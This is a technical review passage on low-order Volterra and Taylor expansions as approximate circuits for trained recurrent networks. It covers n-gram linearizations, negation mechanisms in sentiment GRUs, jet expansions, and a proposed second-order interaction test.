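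Measuring all capacities is difficult for the same reason as estimating Wiener coefficients. With 20 lags there are about 20 million polynomials of degree 10, and each shows some capacity by chance. Researchers usually set a maximum degree and delay and discard values below a threshold. In one test of a 50-unit tanh network whose input was first raised to the ninth power, Benavoli and colleagues found totals above the limit of 50. A stricter threshold removed the excess but also discarded genuine capacity.

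Their alternative uses a polynomial kernel to sum over every degree at once. For a standard tanh network, the usual total began to fall before the recurrent gain reached 1, the edge of instability, while the kernel total rose until that point. They conclude that the usual method misses nonlinear responses near the edge. The two totals are not fully comparable, because the kernel total gives low degrees much more weight. A single input at one lag has a weight of 0.317, compared with 0.032 for a product of three different inputs. A change in how capacity is divided among degrees can therefore alter the kernel total even if the unweighted sum stays the same.

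All these networks had random recurrent weights and received independent inputs. The results show that a tanh network can be nearly linear or strongly nonlinear depending on its gains, but they don't show how nonlinear it would be after training on text or sensor data.

### Averaging over noise instead of inputs

The inputs are not the only possible source of the average. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory*, the average runs over noise inside the network. The theory describes a network in continuous time with the update

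$$dh_t = \big[-\Gamma h_t + a(Wh_t + b) + Cu_t\big]\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t,$$

where $a$ is an activation function such as tanh, $\Gamma$ makes the state decay, $u_t$ is a fixed input signal and $B_t$ is random noise. The output is the expected value of $f(h_t)$.

The derivation follows the probability density of the hidden state instead of the state itself. This density obeys a linear equation even though the network is nonlinear, and a small input adds a small term to the equation. Matching powers of the input's size, as in the derivation for tanh, gives each order of the density in terms of the previous one. Averaging $f$ over these densities gives the Volterra series.

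Each kernel is a correlation function of the network running without input. If the undriven network has settled into a stationary density $\rho_\infty$, the first-order kernel is

$$K(t-s) = E\big[f(h_t)\,\nabla L(h_s)\big], \qquad L = -\log\rho_\infty.$$

The printed version evaluates both factors at the same time point, which would make the kernel constant, but the earlier steps of the derivation give the form above. One can therefore learn how the network would respond to a small input from how its spontaneous fluctuations relate to its later output.

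Suppose a single unit has decay rate $\gamma$, no activation function inside the update, and noise that gives the state a variance of 1. If the output is the state, the kernel is $e^{-\gamma(t-s)}$, the continuous-time counterpart of $w^k$. If the output is $\tanh(h_t)$, the kernel is $0.606\,e^{-\gamma(t-s)}$, where 0.606 is the average slope of $\tanh$, as in the one-step fit. More noise would lower this slope, so these kernels depend on the noise level much as Wiener coefficients depend on the input distribution.

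The convergence theorem assumes a finite time interval, analytic activation and output functions, and sufficiently small inputs, but it does not specify how small the inputs must be for a given network. It also assumes that the state remains in a bounded region with probability one. This cannot hold exactly, because the model's Gaussian noise can push the state out of any such region. The paper calls its assumptions rather restrictive and says they can be relaxed with more technical work.

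A second form of the series connects it to path signatures. The signature of a path is the collection of all its iterated integrals, such as

$$\int_0^t\!\int_0^{s_1} dX^{j}_{s_2}\,dX^{i}_{s_1},$$

which record how changes in one coordinate follow changes in another. Under an extra assumption about the undriven dynamics, the expected output is a limit of linear functions of the signature of an enlarged input path, which combines the input with powers of time. The integrals depend only on the input, and the weights of the network enter only through the coefficients. For the purpose of finding a circuit, this separates what the input supplies from what the network does with it, but the list of integrals is still infinite.

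These results are theorems about a class of noisy networks. They were not tested on trained networks, and they don't establish how many orders a trained network would need. The paper also proves that a network with fixed recurrent weights and a trained readout can be treated as a kernel method, but it leaves open whether the same is true when training changes all the weights.

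## Low-order expansions of trained networks as approximate circuits

Few researchers have checked a low-order expansion against a recurrent network trained on a real task. The two closest studies, from 2020 and 2022, mainly use sentiment analysis, where the network decides whether a review is positive or negative. Both found that simple terms explain a good deal, but they used different measures, some of which are much better evidence about a network's mechanism than others.

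### Four standards

The weakest standard is equal task accuracy. An approximation can classify as many reviews correctly as the network while computing its answers differently. Low one-step error is stricter because the approximation has to reproduce the hidden state, and low rollout error is stricter still. For example, the linear fit to the bistable unit was almost perfect at single steps but lost the stored bit in a long rollout.

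The strictest standard is that the approximation correctly predicts how the output changes under interventions, such as deleting a word or changing part of the hidden state. A network with frozen gates has no rollout error on the recorded sequence, but it can make the wrong prediction when the deleted word controls a gate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. By that definition, an approximate circuit has to pass intervention tests, and the weaker standards are mainly useful as checks that take less work.

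### One matrix product per n-gram

For an update $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, the expansion of Sun and Lu, which is linear in the previous state only, is

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad g(x) = F(0,x), \qquad A(x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big|_{h=0}.$$

Substituting each step into the next gives

$$h_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i).$$

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The term for $x_i$ depends on exactly the words from $i$ to $t$, so each n-gram that ends at the current word has its own matrix product. The final state of a 100-word review therefore has 100 terms.

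For the tanh network with zero bias, the two functions are

$$g(x) = \tanh(Ux), \qquad A(x) = \mathrm{diag}\big(1-\tanh^2(Ux)\big)\,W.$$

Each word multiplies the rows of $W$ by the slopes of the units at that word, which are between 0 and 1. In the two-step example with $w = 0.5$ and both inputs equal to 0.4, the approximation gives 0.5425, and the exact state is 0.5299. With both inputs equal to 1, it gives 0.922 instead of 0.881, while the series in powers of the inputs diverges. Large inputs therefore cause much less error in this approximation than in that series. The remaining error comes from terms of second and higher order in the previous state. Adding the second-order term, $-\tanh(x_2)\,(1-\tanh^2 x_2)\,(w h_1)^2$, changes the result in the first example from 0.5425 to 0.5308.

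For the GRU, let $r$, $z$ and $n$ be the gates and the candidate computed with a previous state of zero, and let $z'$ and $n'$ be the slopes of the sigmoid and tanh at the same point. Then

$$g(x) = (1-z)\odot n, \qquad A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(z) + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z)\odot n' \odot r\big)W_n - \mathrm{diag}(n \odot z')\,W_z.$$

The first part of $A$ keeps the old state, the second passes it through the candidate, and the third describes how the old state changes how much the network writes. The candidate can be positive or negative, so the current word can change the sign of an entry of $A$. In the tanh network, each entry of $A$ has the same sign as the corresponding entry of $W$.

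For the LSTM, Sun and Lu stack the cell and the hidden state into one vector, so $A$ has four blocks. The block that carries the cell forward contains the forget gate, which depends only on the current word. The gate's dependence on the hidden state drops out because the cell it multiplies is zero at the expansion point. The GRU's reset gate loses its dependence on the state for the same reason. The approximation should therefore work badly for a network whose forgetting depends on its state.

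### How well the n-gram terms perform

Sun and Lu trained networks with these simplified recurrences from scratch and compared them with ordinary GRUs and LSTMs. The table gives test results, where higher is better except for perplexity:

| Task | GRU | Simplified GRU | LSTM | Simplified LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short film-review phrases, accuracy | 84.9 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| IMDB, long film reviews, accuracy | 87.2 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
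| AG-news, news topics, accuracy | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Relations between nouns, F1 score | 62.2 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Names of people and places, F1 score | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 110.1 | 111.1 | 109.8 | 113.2 |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 113.3 | 115.2 | 112.4 | 112.6 |

On SST-2, the simplified GRU's lead of 0.4 points is no larger than the variation between training runs. On WikiText-103, its perplexity is about 1.7% higher. Sun and Lu suggest that the higher-order terms carry extra information for predicting words.

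The simplified networks learned their weights without those higher-order terms, and training can compensate for a missing term. The results therefore suggest that many of these tasks don't need products of the old state with itself, but an ordinary GRU may still use them. In the sentiment experiments, Sun and Lu also applied spectral normalization to the recurrent weights of the ordinary networks used for comparison. This limits how much a matrix can stretch a vector and may have lowered those networks' accuracy.

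The sum over n-grams of different lengths mattered. A GRU version that kept only the longest product, the one beginning at the first word, scored 85.0% on SST-2 but 50.2% on IMDB, no better than guessing. The simplified tanh network scored 80.8% on SST-2, against 79.7% for the ordinary one, but it failed to train on IMDB and AG-news.

The negation test comes closer to analyzing a trained network, because Sun and Lu also computed $A$ and $g$ from the weights of ordinary networks after training. They collected 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives and gave each n-gram a polarity score by multiplying its vector by the readout weights. For "not bad", the two-word term is $A(\text{bad})\,g(\text{not})$. In the GRU and the LSTM, putting "not" before a positive or negative adjective generally reversed the polarity score. The simplified tanh network failed to do this for negative adjectives, which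 Sun and Lu attribute to its less expressive $A$.

However, the approximate output for "not bad" also includes the term for "bad", so a reversed two-word term doesn't guarantee a reversed output. Sun and Lu did not check whether the terms predict how a trained GRU's output changes when "not" is deleted. Some scores are also hard to interpret in isolation. In one sentence, the simplified GRU scored "never" as strongly negative and "loses" as strongly positive, and gave mostly positive scores to phrases beginning with "never".

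They did measure the one-step error on trained networks. They gave the approximation the true previous state at each step of the SST-2 test set and divided the distance between the approximate and true new states by the length of the true state. They repeated this with stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training:

| Network | Weaker weight decay | Stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|
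| Tanh | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| GRU | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| LSTM | 46.6% | 33.3% |

These errors are substantial even for a single step. Weight decay reduces them by a quarter to a third, so training choices affect how well a network can be approximated. An analyst would want to know how much the stronger decay lowers accuracy.

Sun and Lu warn that the errors can accumulate over many steps, especially in the LSTM, and that the first-order approximation cannot fully replace the network. If every step adds an error of size $r$ along an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and all the errors have the same sign, the total approaches $r/(1-\lambda)$, or $10r$ for $\lambda = 0.9$. Independent errors with random signs would give a typical total of only $2.3r$ for the same $\lambda$. Along the line attractor of a sentiment classifier, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the error can keep growing,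 so a low one-step error there would be only weak evidence of a low total error.

### Repeating the linearization

The same linear recurrence appears in a method for running nonlinear networks in parallel. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat all the hidden states of a sequence as unknowns in one system of equations and solve it by Newton's method. Each iteration linearizes the update around the current guess for every state and solves the resulting linear recurrence to get the next guess. If the first guess is zero for every state, the first iteration gives exactly Sun and Lu's approximation.

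If we add a third input of 0.4 to the two-step example, the first iteration gives 0.6120 for the third state and the second gives 0.58166, compared with an exact value of 0.58164. Newton's method converges this quickly once the estimate is close, because each new error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one.

Danieli and colleagues trained GRU and LSTM variants with up to 7 billion parameters and found that three iterations were enough in every case. They had redesigned the cells to simplify their Jacobians, so standard cells may need more. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also reports fast convergence on GRUs, but Jacobi iteration, which ignores the Jacobian, converged fast as well. After $k$ Jacobi iterations, a state depends only on the last $k$ inputs, so these GRUs must have forgotten their inputs quickly,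 which makes them an easy case. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) notes that Newton methods can struggle near the edge of stability, where small differences between states stop dying out.

Repeated linearization can achieve a low rollout error on some capable networks. But from the second iteration on, the matrices depend on states computed from all the earlier words, so the terms no longer belong to separate n-grams. At convergence, the matrices are the Jacobians along the actual sequence. They correctly predict the effect of small changes to the word vectors, but may not predict the effect of replacing one word with another, which is usually a large change.

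### How "not" changes the words after it

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to nearly the level of a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word regardless of order. The GRU's line attractor stores the running total of sentiment but doesn't explain how the network uses word order.

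They first trained a GRU on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the values of the next four. Both modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor, where the input Jacobian was different, so the next word had a different effect on the output. The modifier's influence disappeared as the state returned to the line. The deflection lasted one step for "extremely" and four for "not", as the language required.

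A recurrence with two numbers captures the idea:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + q_t.$$

The running sentiment is $s$, the value of the current word is $v$, and $m$ measures how far the state is from the line. Let $q$ be −2 for "not" and 0 for other words. Starting from zero and unrolling gives

$$s_T = \sum_{t} v_t + \sum_{i<t} 0.8^{\,t-i-1}\, q_i\, v_t.$$

This is a Volterra series that stops exactly at order two for sequences of any length, even though $s$ retains its inputs without decay. The word "bad", with value −1, contributes +1 directly after "not", +0.6 with one neutral word in between, and +0.02 with three. A network with a line attractor can therefore have a short expansion if the nonlinearity acts through directions that decay.

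Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for the same mechanism in the Yelp network by starting from a point on the line, feeding in each of the 10,000 most common words, and measuring how much the input Jacobian changed. Words that caused large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". The state took 5 to 10 steps to return to the line after a modifier. Two directions explained 96.2% of the variance in the deflections, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

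They then approximated the input Jacobian at a state $h$ as

$$J_{\text{inp}}(h) \approx J_{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[(h-h^*)\cdot m_p\big]\,A_p,$$

where each $m_p$ is a direction in the state and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix. Multiplying this by the current word gives products of state and input, the kind of second-order term that gates produce. One such term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%.

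Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted these terms by regression on the Jacobians that followed real modifier words. A Taylor expansion would instead use the second derivatives at $h^*$. The two agree if the Jacobian changes linearly over the whole distance a modifier moves the state. Otherwise the regression averages over the curvature, as the fits to typical inputs did in the previous section. The percentages come from the same words used in the fit, so they don't show how well the terms would work for new modifiers.

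### Intervention evidence and a second-order model

To test the mechanism, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the hidden state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace at every step. Accuracy fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words, whereas removing a random three-dimensional subspace made almost no difference. With the modifier subspace removed, the network stopped responding to "not" and "extremely" in example sentences but still added up the sentiment of ordinary words.

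This is strong evidence that the network needs those directions to process context. It doesn't test the sizes of the bilinear terms, because any other mechanism that uses the same directions would break too. A measurement on the artificial language came closer to a numerical test. After a modifier, the linear estimate of the next word's effect on the readout was about 92% accurate compared with the full nonlinear update, but this measurement covered only one step and used the true state after the modifier.

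Two smaller experiments on the Yelp network examined how a word's position in the review changes its effect. The network's trained initial state lies away from the line and acts like an intensifier for the first words. Removing the modifier directions from that state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end also count for more, because a word's effect on the output is large at first and then settles to a lower level over about 50 steps. Adding 50 padding tokens to each review removed this emphasis and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points. Linear paths alone can explain the emphasis on the last words, since different directions in the state decay at different rates.

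The analysis also led them to extend the bag-of-words model. Leaving aside terms for the beginning and end of the document, the extended score is

$$b + \sum_t \beta(x_t) + \sum_{s \le t} \alpha(x_s)\,e^{-(t-s)/\tau(x_s)}\,B(x_t).$$

Each modifier has a strength $\alpha$ and a time constant $\tau$, and $B$ contains the weights of the words being modified. The published model has three sets of modified weights, but they share the same modifier filters in the printed formula, so only their sum matters and one set $B$ is enough.

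With words in one-hot form, this is a second-order Volterra series whose interaction coefficients split into a factor for the modifier, a decay with the lag, and a factor for the modified word. An unrestricted table for 400 modifiers and 90,000 words would need 36 million coefficients at every lag. The test accuracies were:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
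| With modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers and document boundaries | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Plain tanh network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the largest extended model recovers about 90% of the GRU's advantage over bag of words, so second-order terms are enough to get most of the accuracy that context adds on this dataset. But the model learned its weights from the reviews and their labels, without access to the GRU. It even beats the GRU on IMDB, which shows why similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models compute in similar ways.

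Unlike the gated networks, the plain tanh network did no worse when the words were shuffled, responded little to "not" or "extremely", and had no clear modifier subspace. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that such networks are hard to train, since in theory they could implement the same mechanism. The best evidence for second-order terms in trained networks therefore comes from gated networks.

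Sun and Lu's matrix $A(x)$ changes with the current word, and the linear part of that change is a mixed second derivative of the update with respect to the state and the input. The bilinear terms in the other study approximate the same kind of derivative near the line attractor. In both approximations, the old state enters each step linearly, and the current word affects how the step transforms it.

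### Saturated units and several operating points

The deflections caused by "not" are short-lived, but an expansion around a single point is less accurate for units that stay saturated for a long time. First-order attribution estimates an input's contribution by multiplying the input by the gradient of the output. Suppose that earlier words contribute 5 to the input of a forget gate that would otherwise be at 0.5. The gate is then at 0.993, with a slope of 0.0066. The first-order estimate is that removing the words would lower the gate by 0.033, but the actual drop is 0.493. Adding the second-order term only raises the estimate to 0.115.

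A gate that protects a memory is often in this position, so a local expansion may give little credit to the words that keep the memory intact. Redundant words make this worse. If two words each contribute 5 to the gate's input, deleting one lowers the gate from 0.99995 to 0.993, which hardly matters for the next few steps, but deleting both lowers it to 0.5. A method that gives each word one score and adds the scores cannot predict both results.

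One response is to expand around several points at once. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, do this for residual networks such as transformers, where each layer takes a running sum as input and adds its output to it. They expand each layer's nonlinearity around each part of the sum separately, then average the resulting truncated Taylor series, called jets, with weights that add up to 1.

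For $\tanh(p+q)$ with equal weights, the order-zero expansion is $\tfrac12\tanh p + \tfrac12\tanh q$, which completely separates the contributions of $p$ and $q$. At $p = q = 1$, it gives 0.762 and the first-order expansion gives 1.182, while the true value is 0.964. Separating the contributions therefore leaves a remainder, and Chen and colleagues stress that it need not vanish at higher orders. They describe the expansion as a way to rewrite a network and leave the size of the remainder as an empirical question.

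For several GPT models, the average cosine similarity between the expansion's output scores and the model's was close to 1 on 100 sentences. This is encouraging, but cosine similarity does not measure the overall scale of the scores, and a similarity of 0.95 still leaves about 10% of the squared length unexplained. The method also allows the weights to be adjusted for each input to reduce the remainder, which improves the match but does not make the terms more general.

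In preliminary interventions, Chen and colleagues also used the expansion to find components of two language models that seemed to promote particular word endings or phrases, and then removed them. The corresponding output scores fell in every case, as the expansion predicted, but by amounts ranging from 0.0001 to about 12. They suggest that the size varied because other components may have compensated and because they had examined only some of the paths.

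The method doesn't apply directly to a tanh recurrence, which has no running sum that bypasses the nonlinearity. A GRU is a better candidate because its update gate adds part of the old state unchanged.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

A search for newer studies found no test of a low-order expansion on an already trained recurrent network, though some may exist. The results from 2020 and 2022 are therefore the best available evidence, but they describe small networks on older benchmarks. Recent Volterra research has other aims, and Yun and colleagues, for example, optimize polynomial terms as part of a new network. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) surveys attempts since 1991 to relate neural networks to Volterra kernels, including Wray and Green's (1994) use of neural networks to estimate the kernels of simulated systems.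 The paper describes the explosion in complexity as a hard limitation.

*AlgZoo* (Alignment Research Center, January 2026) is the most relevant recent work on trained recurrent networks, though it does not use Taylor series. It is a collection of very small trained networks that are meant to be hard to explain. One is a recurrent network with 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. It reads ten numbers and finds the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

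ARC found units that together track the largest input so far, and others that compute the largest of all but one of the inputs. The analysis covers five of the 16 units. Most of the others have denser connections, and approximation errors matter more as units become more complex. ARC counts an explanation as adequate only if it can be used to estimate the network's accuracy about as efficiently as running the network on random samples, and it has no such explanation for this network.

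Boyd and Chua also used a running maximum to show the limits of finite Volterra series. A polynomial can approximate it over ten inputs, but a low-order polynomial cannot reproduce the sharp change when a new input becomes the largest. "Keep the larger of two numbers" describes such a network much more briefly than a sum of products does. ARC also hand-built a 22-unit network that uses these features and reaches 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it.

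### Testing second-order terms directly

Researchers could use existing tools to test a true second-order expansion on GRU, LSTM and tanh networks trained on the artificial language of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, where the correct interactions are known. They could then repeat the test on Yelp reviews. Parity would be a negative control, because low-order expansions should fail on it.

Choose a point $h^*$ on the line attractor as the starting state and a neutral input $x^*$. Let $\xi_s$ be the difference between the vector of word $s$ and $x^*$, and multiply it by a number $\alpha_s$. The output $y$ for a review of $T$ words then becomes a function of $T$ numbers:

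$$\phi(\alpha) = y\big(x^* + \alpha_1\xi_1,\;\dots,\;x^* + \alpha_T\xi_T\big).$$

Setting every $\alpha_s$ to 0 removes all the words, and setting every one to 1 restores the review. The second-order interaction between words $s$ and $t$ is $\partial^2\phi/\partial\alpha_s\partial\alpha_t$ at $\alpha = 0$. This derivative is −0.210 in the earlier example of an LSTM cell whose second input controlled only the forget gate. Freezing the gates leaves out this interaction.

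The matrix of these derivatives is the Hessian of $\phi$. Automatic differentiation can multiply a Hessian by a vector without building the matrix, using as much computation as a few gradient calculations. Multiplying by a vector with a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere returns every interaction that involves word $s$. For a review of 100 words, 100 such products give the interactions for all 4,950 pairs. With 512 input channels per word, the full Hessian would have 2.6 billion entries.

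These numbers describe one review at a time, but a circuit has to work on many. The analyst therefore splits each interaction by the unit where the two signals meet, as in the tree terms, and ranks the units by their average absolute contribution on one set of reviews. Using absolute values prevents terms with opposite signs from canceling. The analyst keeps the $K$ units with the largest averages and tests this fixed list on other reviews.

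Measuring rollout error means running the linear terms and the $K$ retained units forward with only the words as input. The error should be reported separately for short and long reviews, alongside the errors of the purely linear expansion, the recurrence of Sun and Lu, and $K$ units chosen at random. Frozen gates have no error on a recorded sequence by construction, so they are not a meaningful comparison here.

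The intervention test replaces one word with $x^*$, reruns the original network, and compares the true change in its output with each method's prediction. Freezing the gates is a strong baseline here because it handles saturation exactly as long as the replacement doesn't change the gates. The test should include ordinary words as well as modifiers, so that neither method has an unfair advantage.

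Deleting pairs of words isolates the interactions. Let $y_{-s}$ be the output without word $s$, and define

$$\Delta_{st} = y - y_{-s} - y_{-t} + y_{-s,-t}.$$

In the two-number recurrence above, the phrase "not bad" gives $\Delta = 1 - (-1) - 0 + 0 = 2$, which equals the second-order term $(-2)\times(-1)$. A network with frozen gates is linear in its inputs, once its tanh ratios are frozen too, and therefore always predicts zero. The score

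$$1 - \frac{\sum (\Delta_{st} - \hat\Delta_{st})^2}{\sum \Delta_{st}^2}$$

is 0 for a method that always predicts zero and 1 for perfect predictions $\hat\Delta_{st}$. It becomes negative if the second-order terms do more harm than good, as they might when words saturate a gate.

A few dozen units would be a good candidate for an approximate circuit for negation if they predicted both single and paired deletions well on new reviews, beat frozen gates on the single deletions, and did so in networks trained from different random weights. If $K$ had to keep growing with review length, low-order terms would not give a short explanation of how the network handles context.
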